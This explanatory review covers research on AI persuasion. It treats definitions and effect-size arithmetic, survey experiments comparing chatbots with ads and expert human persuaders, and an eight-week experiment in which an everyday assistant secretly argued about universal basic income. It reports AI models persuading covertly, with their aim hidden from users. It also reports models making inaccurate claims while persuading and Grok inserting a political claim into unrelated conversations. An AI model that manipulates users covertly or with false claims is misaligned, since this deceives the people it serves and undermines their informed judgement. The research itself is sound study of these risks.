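# Field evidence on AI persuasion in real and repeated conversations

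## What counts as field evidence of AI persuasion

AI persuasion is the effect that AI systems have on what people believe, favour or do. Recent research deals mostly with chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can converse on almost any subject. In many experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a topic with a chatbot inside an online questionnaire, and the participants' stated views often shift by a wide margin. Field evidence concerns the same influence in ordinary life, such as when someone asks an assistant for help with a budget, answers a text message from a campaign, takes a call about an overdue loan, or chats with a sales agent on a shopping site.

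Field evidence is scarcer than survey results, and its quality varies widely. It ranges from randomized trials with thousands of participants to news reports that a company has deployed a system.

### Persuading, informing and serving

Persuasion is a change that communication brings about in a person's beliefs (what they take to be true), attitudes (how favourably they judge something) or actions. These can change independently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both attitudes and real petition signatures among 14,779 British adults. In its first experiment, telling the model to fill its replies with information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely people's answers spread), compared with 0.07 for other instructions. Yet signing rose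 by almost the same amount, 12 percentage points with the information instruction and 13 with the others. Across the 15 versions of the conversation, the effect on support barely predicted the effect on signing.

Scholars disagree about whether persuasion requires intent. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) uses a standard definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who defines persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone who has some freedom to refuse. *Artificial Influence* (2023) drops the requirement of intent because a chatbot may change its users' beliefs in ways its designers didn't plan. This broader definition suits field cases, where outsiders seldom know what a company has told its system to do.

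*Persuasion*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow's (2009) review of evidence from economics and neighbouring fields, draws a different boundary. It counts messages, including purely informative ones, but excludes payments and coercion. If an AI sales agent wins an order by offering a discount, the customer may have bought only because of the lower price. The definition still includes manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), treats manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas rational persuasion offers evidence the person can examine.

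Informing and serving a customer are harder to separate from persuasion, and field data often mix them. A chatbot informs when it supplies facts without favouring a conclusion, such as the opening hours of a polling station. It serves when it helps someone do what they had already decided to do. A shopper who wants a jacket and learns from the sales agent that it comes in her size can buy it without changing her mind. A borrower who had forgotten the due date may pay after a reminder. In an experiment that compares an AI agent with no agent, all such sales and repayments count toward the agent's effect. That total is the right measure of what the company gained, but it overstates persuasion. To isolate persuasion, a researcher needs a comparison group that gets the same facts and help without any attempt to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues did this only in part. Their comparison group read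 information cards that were slanted toward one option, so the difference between the groups reflected what a conversation added to slanted text.

Reading a chatbot's replies is not enough to establish whether they persuaded anyone either. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday advice conversations between language models and artificial users, then had another model label the techniques in the replies. They found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. But their list of techniques included logical appeals and encouragement, which are hard to avoid in any helpful answer, and the conversations involved no humans whose beliefs could change. In a study of 10,101 people in three countries, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed anyone's beliefs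 or behaviour. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, cite earlier research in which people's ratings of a message's persuasiveness rarely matched its measured effect.

### Turns, sessions and adaptation

A conversation is multi-turn when each side replies to the other several times, unlike a leaflet or an advertisement, which is a single message. Conversations are repeated when the same person has several separate ones, called sessions, so single conversations with a million different people do not count as repeated. In *Talk2AI*, by Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), 770 Italian adults each held four weekly sessions of ten turns with a chatbot, so the dataset has both features. Carrillo and colleagues count a message and its answer together as one turn, so turn counts from different studies are not always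 comparable. Most survey experiments have one short session. In those of Chen and colleagues, the median participant wrote four messages and received five.

Persuasion is adaptive when its content changes with what the person says. One way a system can adapt is by responding to the person's last reply. Chen and colleagues instructed their chatbot to acknowledge the participant's emotions, answer objections and change its approach based on the responses. Another way is to use stored conversations or notes about the user, as many consumer assistants do. Without this memory, a system starts each session with no information from earlier ones.

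The remaining way is to train the model on past outcomes. A developer records which conversations ended in a donation, a payment or a purchase, and adjusts the model to make replies like the ones in those conversations more common. Even a new user then talks to a model shaped by what succeeded with other people. Results from a chatbot with fixed instructions may therefore understate what its owner could achieve by retraining it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment, the persuasive instruction was only in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's message.

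Persuasion can also be overt or, as in that title, stealth. Overt persuasion happens in a conversation openly devoted to arguing for a position, while in stealth persuasion the AI adds arguments to a conversation about something else without disclosing its aim.

### Four kinds of evidence

In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, randomly assign each one to a message or conversation inside a questionnaire, and then ask for their views. Random assignment means the groups differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference too large to be chance suggests that the conversation caused it. Chen and colleagues, following the political scientist John Zaller, divide persuasion into two steps: a person must first receive a message and can then accept it or not. A survey experiment guarantees the first step by paying participants to receive the message. It can therefore show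 how much a conversation moves people once they are in it, but not how many would ever have started one.

A field experiment uses random assignment in the setting where the behaviour normally happens, such as an app, a forum or a phone call. In their textbook *Field Experiments*, Gerber and Green (2012) judge how far a study counts as a field experiment by whether its treatment, participants, context and outcome measure resemble the real ones. Their example is a study of whether campaign donations buy access to legislators. Researchers could have students play the staff who schedule a legislator's meetings, have real schedulers sort through invented requests, or have donors give randomly chosen sums to actual legislators and then ask for a meeting. The version with actual donations is the most convincing, because real schedulers in a simulation might try to look indifferent to money when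 a researcher is watching.

*Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) reserves the term "natural field experiment" for studies whose subjects go about their daily lives unaware of any research. A study whose participants sign a consent form and install a researcher's app does not qualify, even if they then use the app as they please. Either kind of field experiment can show what effect a system had on those people, in that place, on that topic. Applying the result to another country or a newer model requires further evidence or an assumption.

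Before-and-after data and logs have no randomized comparison. Logs, the records a service keeps of its own use, are the best source on how often people raise a subject and how long they stay with it, but they are poor evidence of cause. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an early case, the classified advertisements that a mail-order seller named Shryer studied in 1912. Each advertisement carried a code that customers quoted when they replied, so Shryer knew how many responses each one drew, but not how many of those customers would have bought anyway. A campaign that counts donations after chatbot conversations has the same problem, because someone who opens a conversation about a candidate may already be warming to that candidate.

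Even a plausible mechanism and encouraging early reports can mislead. Gerber and Green recall a respected medical theory that irregular heartbeats led to heart attacks. Early clinical reports on drugs that suppressed the irregularity were promising, but a large randomized trial then found that two of the three drugs it tested significantly increased deaths and heart attacks.

Some studies use random assignment but still can't show whether talking to a chatbot changes people's opinions. Carrillo and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four models, so their data can be used to compare the models. But all 770 people in the final data talked to a model, so the data can't show how their opinions would have changed over those weeks without one. These 770 were also all that remained of 2,644 registered users after dropouts and quality checks, and people who finish four weekly conversations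 may differ from people who quit.

The last kind of evidence is a report that a deployment took place, such as a news story, a company statement or a court filing. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite the episode to illustrate a common worry that the companies behind chatbots could steer what millions of users believe. It shows that a widely used chatbot can push a political claim on users who asked about something else. It doesn't show whether any of them came to believe the claim, and neither would a count of messages sent or users reached.

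### The average effect and the effect on those who converse

Field experiments produce two different effect sizes for the same treatment, and it is easy to misread a study by confusing them. In an invented example, a researcher assigns 1,000 people to receive an invitation to talk with a persuasive chatbot and another 1,000 to receive nothing. Of those invited, 100 have the conversation, which moves each of them by 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The other 900 do not move. The effect is 5 points among the people who had the conversation, but averages 0.5 points across all 1,000 who were invited.

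That 0.5 is the intention-to-treat effect: the average difference between everyone assigned to the treatment and everyone assigned to the comparison, whether or not they received it. The exposure rate, the share of assigned people who received any of the persuasive content, is 10 percent. Dividing one by the other recovers the effect among the exposed:

0.5 ÷ 0.10 = 5 points

(If some people in the comparison group also came across the content, the divisor is the difference between the two groups' exposure rates.) Both figures are correct. The 0.5 is the effect of the whole effort, and the 5 is the effect of a conversation on the people who had one.

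Comparing the 100 who conversed with the 900 who did not can overstate the effect, because those who conversed may have differed from the start. Suppose the 100 were already interested in the subject and stood at 60 before the conversation, while the others stood at 50. If the 100 then move to 65, the comparison gives a gap of 15 points, three times the true effect of 5. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the exposure rate avoids this error, because both groups of 1,000 contain the same mix of interested and uninterested people, apart from chance differences.

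The division is valid only if assignment affects people solely through the conversation. If the invitation itself stated the argument and moved each of the 900 by just 0.2 points, the average would rise to 0.68 and the estimate would be 6.8 instead of 5. Assignment must also not deter people who would otherwise have had such a conversation, and people in one group must not influence those in the other. The estimate applies only to people who converse because of the assignment, who may be easier or harder to persuade than everyone else. It also depends on what counts as exposure. If the researcher also counts 300 people who saw one passing sentence that had no effect on them, exposure becomes 40 percent and the estimate falls to 1.25.

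Low exposure also makes effects hard to detect. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs roughly 400 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual significance threshold. For a 0.5-point difference, it needs about 39,000 in each group. A field study that finds "no significant effect" with a few thousand people may therefore have missed a real 0.5-point effect.

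A single experiment can be reported with very different effect sizes, as a study from before chatbots shows. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment by Gerber and Green in the 1998 congressional election in New Haven, in which door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8 to 47.2 percent, or 2.4 percentage points across everyone assigned to be canvassed. Canvassers reached only 27 percent of the assigned households, so the effect among those reached was about 9 points. DellaVigna and Gentzkow then divide that by the share of people who would not have voted without canvassing, which gives a "persuasion rate" of about 16 percent.

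Persistence is the share of an immediate effect that researchers can still measure later. If a 5-point effect has shrunk to 2 points one month after the conversation, persistence is 40 percent.

### Five questions for every case

Five yes-or-no questions make very different cases comparable.

1. Natural setting: did people meet the system where they would ordinarily use an app, read a forum or take a call?
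2. Several turns: did each side reply to the other more than once or twice?
3. Several sessions: did the same person come back for separate conversations?
4. Randomized comparison: did chance decide who met the persuasive system and who did not?
5. Outcome that matters outside the study: did the researchers record something like a vote, a payment or a signature, beyond an answer on a rating scale?

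A study can meet one criterion for field evidence without meeting the others. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded signatures on real petitions, which people had to complete on a separate website with their name and email address, but participants reached the petitions through a paid survey. Carrillo and colleagues followed people over four sessions, but measured generosity by asking them to split a hypothetical 100 euros with a charity.

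Few studies have all five properties. Companies that run everyday chatbots have a natural setting and returning users, and could easily randomize, but they have little commercial reason to publish their findings. University researchers do publish, but they usually have to ask for consent and pay people to keep coming back, which makes the setting less like ordinary use the longer a study runs.

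## What survey experiments have found

Most of the precise estimates of how much a conversation with an AI system can change someone's views come from survey experiments. Participants typically rate a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the comparison group has either no conversation or an unrelated one. One unit on the scale is a percentage point (pp). In recent political experiments, the average effect ranges from under 2 pp to about 16 pp, partly because researchers gave the models different instructions and length limits.

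### Single messages and conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, three experiments covering 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants only had to stay for two turns to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

Some participants read a 200-word argument written by the model instead of talking with it. Conversation was more persuasive than the static message by 2.94 percentage points (41 percent) with OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 3.60 points (52 percent) with its larger model, GPT-4.5. In the journal version, Hackenburg and colleagues report an effect of 6.9 points for GPT-4.5's static message, so the effect of conversation was about 10.5 points.

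Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring a message nor arguing in conversation persuaded people more than a generic message did. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 argue against the existing views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on controversial topics in schools. Some participants read a generic message, and some read one tailored to details such as their age, religion and party. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued directly or conducted a "motivational interview", asking questions meant to help people persuade themselves. Attitudes generally shifted by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the interview was often the least effective approach.

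These results conflict less than they seem to. If a message alone has an effect of about 3 percentage points and conversation increases that by 41 to 52 percent, the gain is only 1.2 to 1.6 points. Argyle and colleagues had roughly 300 people per group on each topic and could not reliably detect differences below about 1.5 points. They could easily have missed a gain of that size, although their estimates show no sign of one.

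The two teams also differed in what their conversations added to a single message. Argyle and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of interaction by keeping the arguments alike across conditions, and their analysis of argument summaries suggests that they succeeded. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a 200-word message with a conversation in which the model replied about seven times and could raise many more points. Their gains of 41 and 52 percent therefore combine any benefit of back-and-forth with the benefit of more material. If most of the gain comes from the extra material, both teams got the result one would expect. Argyle and colleagues also used an older model and told it to imitate citizens' ordinary attempts at persuasion. The number of turns explains little of the difference between the results, since it was nearly the same in both studies, at six and about seven.

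The teams agree that tailoring messages to individuals makes them only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information, which increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average and never by more than 1 point. However, the information came from a questionnaire, not from months of earlier conversations.

Learning from the outcomes of earlier conversations helped more, at least with some models. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 such conversations to train a scoring model that predicted which reply would shift a person's view. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This increased the persuasive effect of openly available models by 2.3 pp from a baseline of 7.3 pp, but added only about 0.6 pp for commercial models such as GPT-4.5.

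### Voters and campaign advertisements

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about an unfamiliar policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion about candidates during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

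Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that among more than 2,300 Americans two months before the election, a model that argued for Kamala Harris on policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. The model that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward him. Opposition voters moved about 10 points in the experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles.

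The conversations also changed stated vote choice. In the US, the share intending to vote for Harris was 3.1 pp higher after a pro-Harris conversation than after a pro-Trump one. In Canada, the equivalent difference was 8.4 pp for Mark Carney and 9.8 pp for Pierre Poilievre. These figures compare two opposing conversations, so they combine the effects of both. The pro-Harris model raised the share intending to vote for Harris by 2.1 pp compared with before the conversation.

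Argyle, whose own experiments had found small effects, commented on this study and the 2025 British one in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. She judged that AI persuades effectively, but not extraordinarily well.

According to Waldron, the 3.9-point shift is roughly four times the effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, but the participants in those tests were quite different. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested advertisements and chatbots in the same experiment, as part of a study of 19,145 people and seven models. The topic was whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for in-state college tuition. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with four models raised it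 by 20.3 percentage points on average.

A technical fault left the minimum wage video blank, so Chen and colleagues used an advertising estimate from their 2025 study. After adjusting it for differences between the samples, they estimated an effect of 5.9 pp for the video, compared with 13.6 pp for the chatbots. An older model did not significantly outperform human persuasion in the 2025 study, but newer models appear to. Anthropic's Claude models had the largest overall effects and xAI's Grok the smallest.

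These numbers measure how many people switched to supporting a policy, so they are larger than the average movement on a 0 to 100 scale and cannot be compared with it. The comparison is also per exposure. The median conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so it took much longer than a one-minute video.

### AI against expert human persuaders

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between the two. The studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and many of the people the models were compared with had little reason to try hard.

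Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave the human persuaders a much better chance. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals and then entered a live text chat with a persuader, without being told whether it was a human or an AI. The median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

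The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to world champion debaters. To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and averaged eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each of these expert groups could win up to £1,000.

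| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on attitudes (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about half again as many factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could have been chance. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 pp. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling three experiments.)

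Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. Even the best human's effect was only 9.9 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI lost its advantage when it had to reply about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited an AI's replies to roughly the debaters' length and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 pp, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −1.7 to 1.6. People stayed for as many turns as with the unrestricted AI, so early departures can't explain the loss.

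The restricted AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. This count, known as claim density, is the researchers' main explanation for the AI's advantage. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, average claim density accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for claim density, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans.

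Earlier experiments also suggest that models are more persuasive when they use facts. In the 2025 British study, telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for a plain instruction to be persuasive. When Lin and colleagues told the model to avoid facts in Canada, the rise in intended votes for Poilievre fell from 7.2 to 2.5 pp.

Still, the restriction changed length, speed and claims together, so it can't show which mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

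Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments are the main evidence against treating claim density as a general explanation of AI persuasion. They used the 2025 British study's instruction to provide information and found no overall benefit. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. A model also rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 for persuasive techniques. Heavier use of sources and numbers was not associated with larger attitude changes, but urging people to take a concrete action was. The ratings did not count claims, and the experiments did not randomize the techniques. Claim density fits the British experiments well, but it is a less certain guide to other models and instructions.

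Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. With the information instruction, the share of accurate claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to participants' sense that the persuader had lied. But falsehood did not seem to help in itself, since a model became no more persuasive when the 2025 team told it to invent information. Their most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced an average effect of 15.9 percentage points, and 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. About 30 percent of the claims in those conditions were inaccurate.

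### Donations and petitions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured an action, donating to charity. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve.

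Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something and also got larger gifts from those who gave. The donations were real money, but the amounts were very small and participants had received the money as part of the study. The canvassers also had to type instead of speaking to people as they normally do.

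Attitudes are much easier to measure than actions, but in the first petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, effects on attitudes were a poor predictor of effects on signing. The correlation between the two across the 15 conditions was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, AI conversations raised signing by an average of 19.7 percentage points, and the correlation was 0.18, also indistinguishable from zero.

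In the second experiment, presenting facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 points for a strategy that let the model draw on every technique. Participants' reports of how much they had learned closely tracked changes in attitude but did not track signing.

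One likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes moved mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. A conversation can get a sympathizer to act without changing that person's mind. The correlations are weak evidence because they rest on 15 and 8 data points, and all eight strategies in the second experiment had fairly similar effects on signing, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. Even so, nobody can safely convert a 10-point shift in opinion into an expected number of votes, payments or signatures.

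### How much remains later

A month after their first experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues resurveyed participants who had talked with GPT-4o. Between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect on their views remained.

The American voter experiment produced a lower and less certain estimate of how much persuasion lasts. Lin and colleagues examined whether people who had moved further during the conversation were still further from their starting point at the follow-up. Even assuming that everyone who failed to return had reverted completely, about a quarter of the shift in candidate preference remained. When they compared the randomized groups directly, they estimated that 26 percent remained, but the sample and the effect were too small to distinguish this from zero. The direct comparison relies on fewer assumptions, so a lasting effect on candidate preference is plausible but not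 firmly established. At the follow-up, the researchers could still detect an effect on intended votes for Harris but found essentially none for Trump.

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted all their participants, and 2,782 from the three attitude experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. About 14 percent of the AI's effect and 5 percent of the humans' effect had persisted, and the AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 pp.

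About four and a half months after the conversation, participants received another £1 and made a new decision about giving. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on donations.

The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, meaning they did not publicly commit to an analysis in advance. It still helps answer a common doubt about survey experiments, that participants simply report the opinion they think the researchers want. People are unlikely to keep doing this for months, so some of the original attitude change was probably real. But most of that change had faded, so a campaign that talked to voters in spring could expect only a small part of the initial shift to last until an autumn election.

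### The conditions these experiments share

All these experiments used paid volunteers, most of them from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. The British experiments paid roughly £12 an hour or a fixed fee. Several of the experiments turned away people who failed a writing or attention check. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that people who would never sign up for such conversations may respond differently.

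The researchers also chose the subject, so participants did not have to think of asking a chatbot about the minimum wage. The conversation was the task, and participants gave it sustained attention. Argyle and colleagues required all six turns, and although the British participants could leave after two, most stayed longer. In the elections study, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political settings.

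Researchers usually took the main measurement within minutes of the conversation, while the arguments were still fresh. Most participants had only one conversation about a given issue. Some people in the expert persuader experiments returned for several sessions, but each session within an experiment dealt with a different issue. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore did not test whether repeated conversations about the same issue would sustain or increase the effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla included an overt conversation in their eight-week experiment, so their covert treatment can be compared with it.

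## An eight-week test of covert persuasion in an everyday assistant

Velez and colleagues built a working AI assistant, gave registered voters a month to get used to it, and then secretly instructed some people's assistants to argue against their view of one economic policy. For the next eight weeks, participants could talk to the assistant about anything they liked. In the final survey, some participants whose assistants had no secret instruction had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy. This let the researchers compare covert and overt persuasion on the same issue, with the same questions, among people recruited in the same way. The experiment used a randomized comparison, included many sessions per person and came close to ordinary use, although its outcomes are survey answers.

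### The assistant and its users

The assistant worked much like ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It could search the web, read uploaded files, write code and hold spoken conversations, on a phone or a computer. By default it ran on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model. Users could switch to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 for harder tasks, and 28 percent did so at least once during the eight weeks. Users who already had another assistant could ask it to write a "handoff document" describing their preferences and history, which the study's assistant used to personalize its replies.

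The researchers recruited users by emailing 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota in June and July 2026. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled (4,423 people), and 3,160 of them were active enough to enter the main experiment. They were similar in age to other registered voters but were more often Democrats (51.5 percent, against 39.3 percent of all voters on the three states' files) and more likely to have voted in 2024 (83 percent, against 72 percent).

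During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to complete tasks such as planning a trip, checking political claims and looking up economic data. The tasks were meant to build the familiarity and trust that people lack with a chatbot in a survey experiment. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

On 4 August the researchers sorted participants into blocks of 20 people with similar views and habits, and randomly divided each block among three groups:

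- Stealth (1,422 people): an assistant with the secret instruction for eight weeks.
- Control (1,106 people): an unmodified assistant for eight weeks.
- Overt (632 people): an unmodified assistant for eight weeks, followed by one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot inside the final survey.

The control and overt groups had the same experience until that last conversation, and their opinions just before it were nearly identical. The researchers therefore combined the two groups to compare with the stealth group. About 81 percent of each group answered the final survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

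Participants chose what to talk about, but they had an incentive to talk often because they earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten separate conversations.

### One passing argument

The policy was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because they expected views on it to be relatively easy to change. Politicians seldom discuss it, so many people's views are probably not firm, and similar ideas have had supporters in both parties. AI companies also have a plausible interest in UBI. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, has studied such payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

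UBI also fits into many ordinary conversations. On the platform, economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5 percent. Immigration appeared in only 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent.

The assistant argued against each person's existing position, or in a randomly chosen direction for the few who were neutral. It opposed UBI with 903 people, nearly all of them supporters, and favoured it with 519, nearly all of them opponents. The model was secretly instructed to look for a natural opening when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare, then explain what UBI is and add one or two sentences of argument. It could do this at most once per conversation, and was not to mention UBI if no natural opening came. In an invented example, someone who asks how to budget after losing shifts at work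 gets the budget, followed by a remark that a guaranteed monthly payment would help cover gaps like this.

The model slipped arguments for UBI into conversations more often than arguments against it. With the first draft of the instruction, it raised UBI in 8 of 40 test conversations when in favour and 2 of 40 when opposed. The researchers then used an automated method to revise the wording. With the final version, tested on 100 new opening messages, the model raised UBI in 30 percent of cases when in favour and 23 percent when opposed. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each insertion sounded forced. If it judged a reply's closing paragraph forced, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

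### How much argument reached people

The stealth group had 92,308 sessions, or about 65 per person. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the group to come across UBI at least once, but after five weeks only a third had.

On 9 September the researchers put an economics story at the top of each user's daily news digest in all three groups, and a week later they added suggested conversation topics about economics and personal finance to everyone's home page. By the end, 60 percent of the stealth group had had at least one conversation in which the assistant mentioned UBI. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. Overall, the assistant raised UBI in about 3.4 percent of the stealth group's conversations.

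The 60 percent figure overstates how many people encountered an argument, because it includes mentions where the assistant failed to take its assigned side. When assigned to oppose UBI, the assistant often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing some doubt. By the researchers' stricter count, 44.4 percent of the stealth group had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued for its assigned side. The average was 1.2 such conversations per person over eight weeks, or 2.7 among people who had any. Fewer than 1 percent of people in the other two groups encountered such an argument by chance.

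Velez and colleagues attribute the low exposure largely to a shortage of natural openings, but the assistant's restraint also contributed. A classifier found messages that could have led the assistant to raise UBI in about 18 conversations per participant, more than a quarter of the total. In the stealth group, the assistant mentioned UBI in only 11 percent of these conversations. The classifier's standard was generous, so many of the openings were probably poor. Still, a company less worried about discovery would have had many more chances to make its case.

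### Effects on opinion

The researchers combined the final survey's three questions about UBI into an index. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved the index 0.034 SD toward the side the assistant had argued, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 0.069 SD, so the true effect could be zero and is unlikely to be much more than twice the estimate.

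Velez and colleagues call the result statistically significant based on a one-sided test (p = 0.025), which checks only for movement in the expected direction. They registered this test in advance, so they did not choose it to make a weak result look significant. A two-sided test, which also checks for movement the other way, would give a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

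One overt conversation moved the index by 0.36 SD (interval 0.305 to 0.412), or 0.49 points on the five-point scale. This was roughly ten times the stealth effect.

To illustrate the difference, the researchers treated one question, about a UBI of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal, counting support as a yes and every other answer as a no. The stealth treatment shifted this hypothetical vote 1 percentage point toward the assigned side (interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the overt conversation shifted it 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9). Because the stealth interval includes zero, the experiment doesn't establish that stealth persuasion changed any votes on such a proposal, but it doesn't rule out a shift of 3 points either.

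The stealth effect seemed larger among opponents of UBI, whom the assistant tried to persuade in favor of it (0.057 SD), than among supporters, whom it tried to persuade against it (0.022 SD). The overt conversation had the reverse pattern, moving supporters by 0.42 SD and opponents by only 0.22 SD, so supporters weren't harder to persuade in general. The patterns probably differed because the everyday assistant argued against UBI less often and less forcefully than it argued for it. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is suggestive at best.

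The estimated effect of stealth persuasion showed no upward trend during the treatment, even though a familiar assistant can return to a subject week after week. Seven weekly surveys repeated one of the UBI questions, and the estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD. None differed reliably from zero.

This is only weak evidence that the effects of repeated exposure do not accumulate. Through the first five of the eight weeks, two thirds of the stealth group had not come across UBI at all, so most people had no exposure that could accumulate. The weekly estimates were also so imprecise that they could have missed an effect as small as the one in the final survey.

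### Adjusting for exposure

Low exposure accounts for part of the tenfold gap. Nearly everyone in the overt group who took the final survey had the persuasive conversation, while many people in the stealth group never encountered an argument. Dividing the stealth effect by the exposure rate estimates the effect on those who did encounter one.

| Who counts as exposed | Exposure rate | Effect among the exposed (SD) | Overt effect is larger by |
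|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the stealth group (no adjustment) | 100% | 0.034 | about 11 times |
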